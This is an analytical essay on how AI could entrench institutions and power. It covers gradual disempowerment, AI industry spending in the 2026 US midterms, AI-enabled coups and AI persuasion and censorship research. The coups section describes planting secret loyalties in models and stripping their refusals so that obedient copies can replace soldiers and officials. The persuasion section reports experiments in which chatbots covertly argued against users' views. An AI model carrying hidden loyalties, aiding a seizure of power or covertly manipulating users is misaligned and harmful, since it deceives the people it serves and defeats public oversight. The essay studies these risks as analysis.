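An old benefits system is harder to replace than Google's code. Google's engineers could ask colleagues what a piece of code was for and test whether it still worked. In a benefits agency, a strange line of COBOL might be a mistake from 1985 or the only surviving record of how the agency interprets a statute. A translation that reproduces every result would preserve the mistakes along with the rules, and someone with legal authority has to decide which lines are mistakes.

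AI can also make it easier to change one institution at a time. In the earlier table, a mismatched pair was worth 7 because the new half worked badly with the old one. Suppose AI can cheaply write software that passes information between the two, raising the value of a mismatched pair to 11. The first change then gains 1 and the second gains 3. The institutions are still complementary, but the trap disappears because neither has to wait for the other to change.

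AI helps most when institutions use incompatible file formats, computer programs or paperwork, and does little when their interests conflict. It can draft an amendment to a law on medical negligence within minutes, but a majority still has to vote for it. AI therefore weakens complementarity much more for a company's choice of software than for a political settlement.

If an agency uses AI to replace its COBOL with ten million lines of new code and dismisses the last people who understood the old system, it may need AI to maintain the new one. It could probably change AI suppliers quite easily, because another model could read the same code, but it could hardly go back to doing the work without AI.

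### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this kind of dependence could spread through whole societies until people lose control of them, even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any plan by AI systems to seize power. They think economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well mainly because these systems need human labour and thought. That need may matter more than visible means of control such as voting and consumer choice, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

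Wages make up about 60% of American output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI replaces most workers, households lose their main source of income and with it much of their influence over what firms produce. This process can start before AI can do the work, because if people expect AI to take over a job, fewer of them train for it, and employers then need AI more.

Cultural movements that badly harmed their followers used to run short of people to sustain them. AI systems could spread their ideas without needing followers. States would also have less reason to look after citizens whose work and taxes they no longer need.

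Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments tried to correct the economy by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, the burden would shift to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their income just as the government came to depend less on them. Influence between the systems can also do harm, as when the tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* compares the usual replies that one system can correct another to a shell game, in which people always point to whichever system they aren't examining, although all of the systems are coming to depend less on people at the same time.

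In terms of complementarity, the claim is that using AI in one system raises the returns to using it in the others. Kulveit and colleagues give plausible channels and historical parallels for this, but they don't try to measure it, as Hall and Gingerich did for labour relations and corporate governance. They do propose measures, such as AI's share of national output and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. The adoption figures for late 2026 suggest that the process, if it has begun, has not got far in most workplaces.

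*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues, in the first of several objections, that people would still own the companies, land and computers. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, and if it does earn wages, governments can tax them. A few people would then have great power, but humanity as a whole would stay in control. This is a good objection to the claim that everyone loses power, but it is consistent with most people losing it, and an arrangement that serves a small group of owners could last just as long. The objection also relies heavily on the state to enforce ownership, and the state is one of the systems in question.

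The same essay doubts that the leaders of a few governments and AI companies would let competition ruin them if they had AI that told them the truth. They could see what was coming and would be few enough to reach an agreement. The essay guesses that complete disempowerment with well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. That seems right for leaders who really control their institutions, but it is less convincing where the AI serves the institution and not the person at its head. British officials, for example, collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in the rates.

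Another objection is that people can deal with a gradual problem as it develops, with better information and better AI than they have today. The breast-screening example suggests that this works only up to a point, because there is little sign of harm while a step is still easy to reverse, and by the time the harm is obvious, five or six bodies may have to act at once. Waiting therefore makes most sense for changes that one body can still undo alone, and least for those that end training or remove the last people who can do the work.

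Jedlička objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters used collective bargaining and strikes to demand rules on AI in 2023. Workers displaced by AI are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Worker protections may also soften the shock in the European Union. Jedlička admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, so resistance may change how AI spreads without stopping it.

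AI may also gain organised defenders. Jedlička imagines AI companies, their employees and the many firms that supply or serve them forming a bloc of "AI-loyalists" with a shared interest in AI's expansion. Hospitals that could no longer staff a second reader and agencies that could no longer maintain their own software would have reasons to side with this bloc, even if they had never wanted to depend on AI.

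## Turning AI wealth and capability into political power

The richest members of such a bloc would be the AI companies, their founders and their investors. Mahoney's power explanation implies a sequence in which an arrangement enriches a group, the group buys influence or receives it from officials, and the group uses that influence to protect the arrangement.

Each step in turning AI wealth and capability into political power can fail. The gains have to depend on the arrangement, since a company that would earn just as much under other rules has no reason to defend the present ones. They also have to go to fairly few people, because favorable rules benefit a whole industry and everyone in it would rather leave the work of securing them to others. Influence requires officials who respond to money, expertise or the prospect of investment even when voters want something else. Finally, the people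 with influence have to agree on what to protect, then turn their influence into something that lasts.

That last condition matters most for duration, because a statute stays in force after the campaign money is gone. Pierson's *Goodbye to Pluralism?* (2015) describes much of politics as an attempt to turn a temporary victory into lasting rules. For example, when the United States deregulated its airlines, it abolished the agency where the older airlines had the most leverage. Competition then drove many high-cost airlines, the strongest opponents of deregulation, out of business.

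Companies don't have to pay for all of their influence. In 1976 the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who had argued that power in America was widely dispersed, conceded that business is much more powerful than an ordinary interest group. Governments need companies to invest and create jobs, so officials have a reason to consult them. The largest cloud investors can probably get meetings with officials without donating to anyone.

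### Influence that is hard to see

Researchers have had surprising difficulty showing that money buys policy. They have found very little evidence that donations or lobbying systematically affect votes in Congress (Pierson 2015, *Power and path dependence*). One large study of lobbying found virtually no connection between a group's resources and the outcome.

Pierson thinks these researchers were wrong to focus on open fights. A much weaker side seldom fights openly, so most of the fights researchers can observe are between well-matched opponents. The stronger side may also not need new victories, because existing law already reflects its past ones.

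Control of the agenda is a less visible form of power. A legislative leader can defeat a bill by never scheduling a vote, so no one has to oppose it publicly. Another form is the anticipated reaction, in which people drop a proposal because they expect powerful opponents to kill it. Pierson's example is the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance reform of 2010. American insurers paid over $10,000 for a normal birth, compared with a Dutch price of $2,824. Yet serious price controls had largely disappeared from the plan before Congress began writing the bill, so no roll-call vote recorded this victory for hospitals and drug companies. The plan's architects remembered how lobbyists had helped defeat an earlier reform, and the two industries needed only one Democratic senator to block this one.

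Opponents may eventually stop resisting. Critics of this idea objected that nobody can study a conflict that doesn't happen. The political scientist John Gaventa answered them with a history of a poor Appalachian mining valley, where open rebellion gradually gave way to acquiescence.

By this reasoning, a loud and expensive fight over AI regulation suggests neither side has won yet. It would be a worse sign if legislators quietly stopped proposing rules that most voters still wanted.

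### Who paid for the 2026 midterms

The US congressional elections of November 2026 were the first large test of whether AI wealth could be turned into political power. Two networks of super PACs took part. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
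|---|---|---|
| Largest known backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic ($20 million, which the network may not spend on elections) |
| Money raised | $125 million by the end of 2025 | $80 million by June 2026 |
| Spent by the end of June 2026 | Over $24 million | $20 million |
| Main demand | Light regulation under a single national rulebook | Stronger safeguards, with state laws staying in force until Congress passes adequate ones |

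Most of these figures come from CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), which relies on the groups' own fundraising totals. Stan's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026) reports the gifts from Andreessen and Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI companies.

Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that staff at the rival companies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave Public First's super PAC more than $2 million, and that Dario Amodei gave $1 million.

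Much of the money is difficult to trace. Public First's main nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, and it supplied about three quarters of the funds of Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's Democratic arm. Anthropic's gift was for educating the public about AI policy, but a gift like that can free up other donations for campaigns. The Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a complaint alleging that two super PACs in the opposing network, Leading the Future, unlawfully hid who ultimately received their payments.

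### What the Bores primary cost

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in Manhattan. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that requires safety reporting from AI companies. Leading the Future attacked him and Public First supported him in the Democratic primary.

Published totals for this race differ by several million dollars. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, counted $21.3 million. For Fortune, Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. The groups' reports to the Federal Election Commission explain most of the difference:

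| Group | Position on Bores | Reported spending |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against | $8.16 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For | $15.03 million |
| You Can Push Back, by 4 June | For | $1.90 million |
| Dream NYC, by 4 June | For | $0.58 million |
| Total | | $25.67 million |

The first row comes from Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) and the second from its *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), both of which compile the official filings. By these figures, the two networks spent $23.2 million in total. Sledge's figure covers the same two networks but is $1.9 million lower, perhaps because it omits late or corrected reports.

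Rogelberg also included other groups that supported Bores, such as You Can Push Back, launched by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, and Dream NYC, whose largest donor was an Anthropic employee. Spending after 4 June explains at least part of the remaining gap. Citation Needed, another tracker, lists later advertising by You Can Push Back and Guardrails Alliance. So $27 million is a reasonable figure for everyone involved in the AI fight, and $23 million for the two networks.

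Spending totals for this race depend heavily on when they were counted. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows a total of $3.9 million for Bores by about 9 June. The primary was on 23 June, so the group spent roughly $11 million in the last two weeks.

### What the money bought

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. The result did little to advance light regulation, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a moratorium on building data centres, and promised on election night not to take his cues from either company. Lasher had been the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. In *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks made him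 famous. Calvin credits the backlash with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of winning.

Leading the Future also lost its most expensive race in November, after spending $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost too, although it was a good year for Democrats generally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

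By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, and two more had yet to face voters. But the networks mostly supported incumbents, who usually win anyway. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The November results are therefore weak evidence about whether AI money can swing an election. Spending on safe seats makes more sense as a way to gain the goodwill of people who will be in Congress regardless. Pierson cites research suggesting that lobbying mainly gets legislators to work harder on things they already support, and this spending might have a similar effect.

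The spending could also have worked by frightening legislators who weren't on the ballot. At $8 million per attack, $125 million pays for about 15 attacks, far too few to change Congress directly, but legislators don't know which of them will be targeted next. In an essay for The Nation, Bores called the spending an intimidation campaign (Bores, 2026). Leading the Future's co-leader, Josh Vlasto, had advised Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that crypto super PACs spent over $130 million on the 2024 general elections and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown. Congress later passed a major law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency.

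The best evidence of something similar in AI comes from New York's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties before she signed it. Leading the Future then supported the final law but still spent $8 million against Bores for having wanted a stronger one. Hochul may have acted for other reasons, though, since the changes brought the law closer to California's.

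There is little sign so far that legislators have stopped pushing for AI regulation. Doug Fiefia, whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI money and won a seat in the Utah state senate. Brad Carson, who runs Public First's nonprofit, told CNBC that he was seeing more AI bills in Congress. He has an interest in saying so, and legislators may not react until the next election approaches. A better test would compare the sponsors of strict AI bills in 2027 and 2028 with those from before the attack on Bores, especially among legislators who could face a difficult primary.

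The researcher Molly White told Michigan Public in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the political antagonism mirrored the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. The two sides' spending did not cancel out in dollars, even in the Bores race, where Public First's super PAC spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Rogelberg reported that, as of late June, this was the only race in which both sides had really fought.

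The rivalry between the networks probably matters more for deterrence than for the results of particular races. Carson says Public First wants candidates to know that they can raise AI policy without facing an attack alone. This protection covers only positions that one of the networks is willing to support. For example, a politician who wants to ban frontier models can't expect much help from a network funded by Anthropic, which develops them.

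The results mostly support the view that the money failed to win elections. It may still have a deterrent effect, but early evidence suggests that the effect is not strong, partly because a second group of wealthy donors offered protection.

### Why the companies spend so little

The two networks raised about $205 million, or about one seven-thousandth of Anthropic's value after its share sale. If spending that much raised the company's value by just 0.1%, the gain would be $1.5 billion, more than seven times the amount spent.

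The political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked in 2003 why there was so little money in American politics. According to Pierson, they blamed about equally donors' preference for letting others pay and the fact that money seemed to make little difference to election results. Free-riding should be a smaller obstacle in AI than in most industries, because so few companies share the benefits. The donors seem more likely to doubt that additional campaign money would buy them much, and Altman's remark also suggests this.

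There are also cheaper ways to gain influence. American corporations have spent about $13 on lobbying for every dollar their political committees spend on campaigns. Pierson takes this ratio seriously because companies with long experience of politics presumably know what works. Lobbyists can also offer access, and he cites evidence that former congressional staff lose much of their market value as lobbyists when their old boss gives up an important position.

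AI super PACs also accounted for a modest share of outside spending, about 2%. Stan reports that they spent $79 million on House and Senate races, and outside groups of all kinds spent $3.69 billion, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

The companies could still spend far more next time. One per cent of what Anthropic raised in its share sale is about four times the two networks' combined funds. A company facing a law that threatened its survival might spend that much even with a low chance of success.

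### Moving the fight to Washington

The networks disagree most about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption is also the clearest opportunity to turn present influence into a lasting advantage, because it changes where people can contest AI policy.

If each of the 50 states has an independent 4% chance of passing a strict AI law in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. A large developer might then follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, since running a separate safety process for each state would be expensive. If only Congress can pass such a law, and its chance is 10%, the developer is much less likely to face one. Companies also have unusually strong influence in Washington. By one calculation that Pierson cites, corporations and trade associations outspent unions, consumer groups and environmental groups on federal lobbying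 by 34 to 1.

Pierson gives a much graver example of how long such a move can affect politics. In 1877 Republicans secured the presidency after a disputed election by agreeing to withdraw federal troops from the South. Later conflicts over the rights of black southerners took place within the states, where segregationists had the advantage. The resulting regime shut most black citizens out of politics for nearly a century. AI companies would move the contest the other way, from the states to the federal government, but the move would again favour one side.

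Federal laws are hard to pass, which currently protects state AI laws from being overridden. By July 2026, Republicans in Congress had tried and failed several times to override them, although Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, called an override the foundation of anything his party would do. If an override passes, the same difficulty will protect it from repeal, so it could long outlast the majority that passed it.

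The content of any federal replacement matters as much as whether Congress overrides the state laws. Carson accepts that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who works on AI policy, told CNBC that both parties disapprove of overriding state laws without replacing them. A federal law with real safeguards could be a lasting settlement that protects the public, but without them it would mainly protect the companies. Meanwhile, companies remain active in state politics. Meta funds super PACs in Texas and California, and it and Google both support another for California's legislative races.

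### The votes against data centres

On the day of the midterms, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) reports that the measures were spread across ten states and would restrict construction. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026).

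Greif and Laitin describe arrangements that weaken their own support, and these votes are an example. The industry needs data centres to grow, and each one can create a new group of unhappy neighbours. Most people have no such direct reason to organise against AI models. In a March poll that Rogelberg cites, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but in a separate survey AI ranked only 29th in importance among 39 issues. A ballot measure on a local data centre lets people act on that concern without making AI their main reason for choosing a candidate.

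Opposition to data centres doesn't always carry over to other elections. In Utah, the Republican congressman Blake Moore won his primary even though he had not directly opposed a huge proposed data centre that his challenger had made a central issue. Opposition can also help established companies, whose existing sites become more valuable when towns refuse new ones.

### Rulers who need fewer people

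People who use money to gain political power still have to persuade someone, whether a voter, a legislator or a governor. AI may also give power to those who control it by reducing how many people they need to persuade.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a ruler would face fewer refusals if AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials. People who seize power have always needed others to carry out their orders, and those others can refuse, stall or warn the public. South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament, but legislators met and voted it down within hours. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

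Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of warning its targets. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI reduces the number of people needed to 20, that chance rises to 82%. The true figures would differ because people's choices aren't independent: they watch one another, and soldiers often join whichever side they expect to win. But a smaller group is still easier to select, pay and monitor.

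Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. The head of a government or company could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to that person rather than to the law. Someone with access to training could give a model a secret loyalty that its other users don't detect. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is very good at planning, cyberattacks or designing weapons.

The same change would help a ruler stay in power. A ruler who depends on AI has fewer generals and ministers to reward, and strikes by officials or mutinies by soldiers do less damage. This makes the upheavals that Mahoney expected to break power loops less likely. This mechanism could also make elections irrelevant, whereas the chain from AI wealth to political power has to survive them repeatedly.

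Refusal by soldiers and officials has never been a very reliable safeguard, but it makes a plot to seize power riskier. Many dictators have found enough willing soldiers, and officials often carry out orders they dislike. Still, some would-be rulers probably never try because they doubt that the army would obey.

A ruler with AI would still need people to supply chips, repair power lines and maintain the data centres. If only a few dozen engineers can keep the systems running, each gains leverage that an ordinary soldier never had. However, a ruler can also pay such a small group extremely well and watch them constantly.

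AI systems could themselves refuse to help with illegal seizures of power. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their models to refuse and to test them for hidden loyalties. A well-trained model might resist bribes and threats better than a frightened conscript. But copies of one model will tend to make the same decision, whereas soldiers can each decide differently. If the training fails, or someone removes the refusals, all the copies may obey.

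Competition also offers some protection. Followers have usually matched the leaders' models within months, which makes it hard for one group to keep a decisive ability to itself for years. But competition helps much less against a coup, which can be over in days. A group with a four-month lead would have plenty of time to carry one out, and the old government would not necessarily return once others had equally good models.

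Most armies and government offices still depend overwhelmingly on people, so legislators have time to require that several officials approve any use of AI for force or surveillance. Such rules will be easier to pass while governments still need the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants and therefore have a reason to listen to them.

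## Legitimacy when AI systems supply the information

Rulers also need less help from soldiers and officials when most people accept their rule. Legitimacy, the last of Mahoney's four explanations for why institutions persist, sustains an arrangement through what people believe about it. The belief can be active approval, as when someone defends a constitution they admire, or mere acquiescence, as when someone pays a tax they dislike because they can't imagine a country without it.

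Propaganda, or communication meant to make people believe an arrangement is legitimate, is only one source of legitimacy, and it often fails. People may also accept an arrangement because it works well, because they are used to it, or because they had a say in it. Ferrara cites research in which people accepted unwelcome outcomes more readily if the procedure looked fair or gave them a sense of influence, even an illusory one.

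Belief in its legitimacy saves an authority money and effort. Suppose someone would gain $100 by breaking a rule that carries a $1,000 fine. They will obey only if they think they have at least a 10% chance of getting caught. If breaking the rule would also trouble their conscience as much as losing $80, a 2% chance is enough, so the authority needs only a fifth as many inspections. If it paid people to comply instead, it could offer each person $20 rather than $100. Similarly, an AI developer that customers trust can keep them with smaller discounts.

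Machiavelli, as Ferrara recounts, thought people were easy to persuade but hard to keep persuaded, so a ruler needed force for when they stopped believing. AI could make belief easier to maintain in three ways. Models could argue with people directly, as often as necessary. AI assistants could shape opinion through what they routinely mention and leave out. And today's opinions and official statements could become training data for the models people consult later.

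### Better than the best debaters

AI models are now very good at changing people's minds in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people. In the tests of political opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

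| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13–14 |

The models' main advantage was volume. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the models' replies to human length and speed, the models only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the truth had no consistent advantage when models argued for or against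 conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. AI had also raised far more for charity than professional fundraisers had, but after about four and a half months neither had a detectable effect on new donations.

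AI may be better at producing doubt than conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which a model tried to strengthen or weaken people's existing views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they made anyone more confident. If this holds more generally, AI could help a regime by making its critics less sure of their views, though it would do little to create enthusiastic supporters. Critics could use the same method to weaken support for the regime.

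### Why covert persuasion moved so few people

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation, but in ordinary chatbot use the subject has to come up first. To test persuasion under those conditions, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

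Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The gap is smaller in standard deviations (0.034 against 0.36), but the open conversation's effect was still roughly eleven times as large.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it, which helps to explain this gap. If covert argument works as well as an open conversation on anyone who hears it, but only one user in 20 raises the subject, the average shift is about 1 point. A small average can therefore come from rare exposure as well as from weak arguments, and covert persuasion might shift opinion more on a subject that people ask about every day.

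Getting people's attention has also been the main difficulty outside experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an American campaign that sent chatbot messages to voters in 2026. Only 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand people targeted. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale for how far they had spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. AI has still made persuasion somewhat cheaper. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports an estimate of $48–75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

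A regime or company that wants to shape belief unnoticed therefore faces a trade-off, because the methods that are easiest to hide seem to be the least effective. A one-point shift could decide a close election, but it would hardly save a regime that most people reject, and a popular regime doesn't need it. A company would also risk its reputation for that shift, since any employee who saw the chatbot's instructions could leak them.

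States have a way around this trade-off that companies mostly lack. Velez and colleagues note that chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations, but a government could make such conversations part of school or military training. China's Xuexi Qiangguo app already teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping, the country's leader. Nobody knows whether people would be as open to persuasion in compulsory sessions as in paid experiments.

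Eight weeks is also too short to show how much the effects of covert argument build up over many years. Suppose each eight-week period adds 1 point. If earlier gains fade by about 30% every eight weeks, as they did for Hackenburg and colleagues, the total levels off at around 3 points. If nothing fades because the argument never stops, the total passes 30 points within five years.

They also change what a few thousand people hear while their friends, teachers and newspapers stay the same. If a whole country used one slanted assistant, people would also hear its slanted claims from one another, which might strengthen the effect. But they would also have many more chances to notice the slant and compare the answers they got.

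### What assistants leave out

An assistant can shape belief without arguing for anything, and political censorship is the clearest example. Chinese companies must pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, and its output must uphold "core socialist values". In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

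Some Chinese models also withheld or replaced facts in their answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Another, asked about internet censorship, said that the government manages the internet according to law but did not mention the system that blocks foreign websites. DeepSeek's answers missed the key facts about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models.

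Government rules probably explain much of the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, so weaker technology can't be the whole reason. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but a model's country of origin mattered more than the language of the question. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before the rules took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove that the rules caused the refusals. The models date from 2023 and early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

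Users can infer from a refusal that a subject is sensitive, but a fluent answer that leaves something out gives them no such sign. Velez and colleagues tested covert argument, so their 1-point result doesn't measure the effect of omission. Omission may be better at producing acquiescence, since people can't prefer an alternative they have never heard of. Ferrara describes experiments in which people found reasons to accept restrictions that looked certain and permanent, but resisted those that might never take effect. An assistant that always presents an arrangement as settled could have a similar effect without arguing for it.

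Slants appear in other countries' models too. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* finds that how favourably models rate political figures varies with the developer's region and the language of the question. Training data, supported languages and local moderation rules all vary by region, so it is hard to tell which matters most. Developers can also change a model's political behaviour quickly. In the United States, xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic.

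Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers can influence public debate through the positions their models will and won't argue for. The choice of model also matters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people in which Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven tested and Grok the least. If the most persuasive model helps only one side of a dispute, giving both sides access to it doesn't make the contest fair.

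### When official text trains the next model

Models can learn a political slant that their developers didn't intend. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared a large public training dataset with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese government had scripted or an official app had distributed. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of the dataset, shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that filtered out those sites would miss most of the official text.

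Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by training Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, further on the scripted articles. After training on 6,400 of them, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text also made its answers more favourable, but to a lesser degree.

Commercial models show a pattern that fits this explanation. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same political questions, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75% of pairs. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%. Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models tended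 to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and outsiders don't know exactly what those companies train on. But several of the tests gave similar results with the newest models in 2026.

State media's influence could be strongest in languages with little other text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in western China.

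All this evidence is about how official text affects a model's answers. For a self-reinforcing loop, those answers also have to influence what people publish, and later models have to train on what they publish. Suppose 60% of what people write about an institution is favourable, and a model trained on it gives favourable answers 60% of the time. If half of all new text then comes from the model, the next training set is still 60% favourable, so the loop has added no support.

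The loop can still keep models repeating an old opinion for a while after people have abandoned it. If only 40% of what people write is now favourable, the next training set is 50% favourable, the one after that 45%, and the one after that 42.5%. Models would increase support only if they exaggerated the majority view or if someone, such as a government, kept adding favourable text.

The training loop is slower than a conversation, but its effects may last much longer because a published article remains available for every later training run unless someone removes it or the developer filters it out.

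### Warnings, rivals and retraining

Users can become harder to persuade if they know a chatbot's purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a campaign's chatbot about a policy. The chatbot had less effect when participants were told it was meant to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a short, general warning before the conversation made people harder to persuade.

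Warnings don't always work, though. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory didn't detectably weaken the AI's effect, but removing its facts and counterarguments did. Perhaps warnings make people discount a campaign's claims more than solid evidence, which would be a good outcome. People may also be less defensive with AI than its critics hope. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone talked to an AI but some believed it was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little chance of changing its mind, and so it persuaded them more.

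Developers can face a backlash when users notice manipulation. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate pictures. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes how people in Britain and the United States penalise political campaigning by AI. But such reactions deter developers only from slants that users are likely to detect.

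Competing models make a slant easier to detect, as long as they don't all share it. Suppose three models each leave out an important fact 30% of the time. If they do so independently, someone who asks all three will miss it only about 3% of the time. If all three omit it because they learned from the same web text, asking them all is no better than asking one. Competition therefore works better against one company's deliberate slant than against a gap in everyone's training data, and it helps only people who consult more than one source.

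Followers' open-weight models are another safeguard, because users can retrain them. If a few thousand articles can push a model towards a government's position, a few thousand others can probably push it back. Developers can also filter the original training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered out Russian state propaganda and Russian text on certain topics, because Russian law had suppressed the opposing views. Such filtering requires political judgement too, and a corrected model protects only the people who use it.

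### A competitive market and a licensing state

In a competitive market, an arrangement's critics and defenders can both use persuasive AI. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the effect of conversations that promoted conspiracy theories, but someone has to be able to offer those corrections. A developer that promoted its own interests too openly would also give customers a reason to leave. Belief will therefore probably do little to protect one developer's market position. Assumptions that all developers share, such as that people will always need large AI companies, may last longer because no rival has a reason to challenge them.

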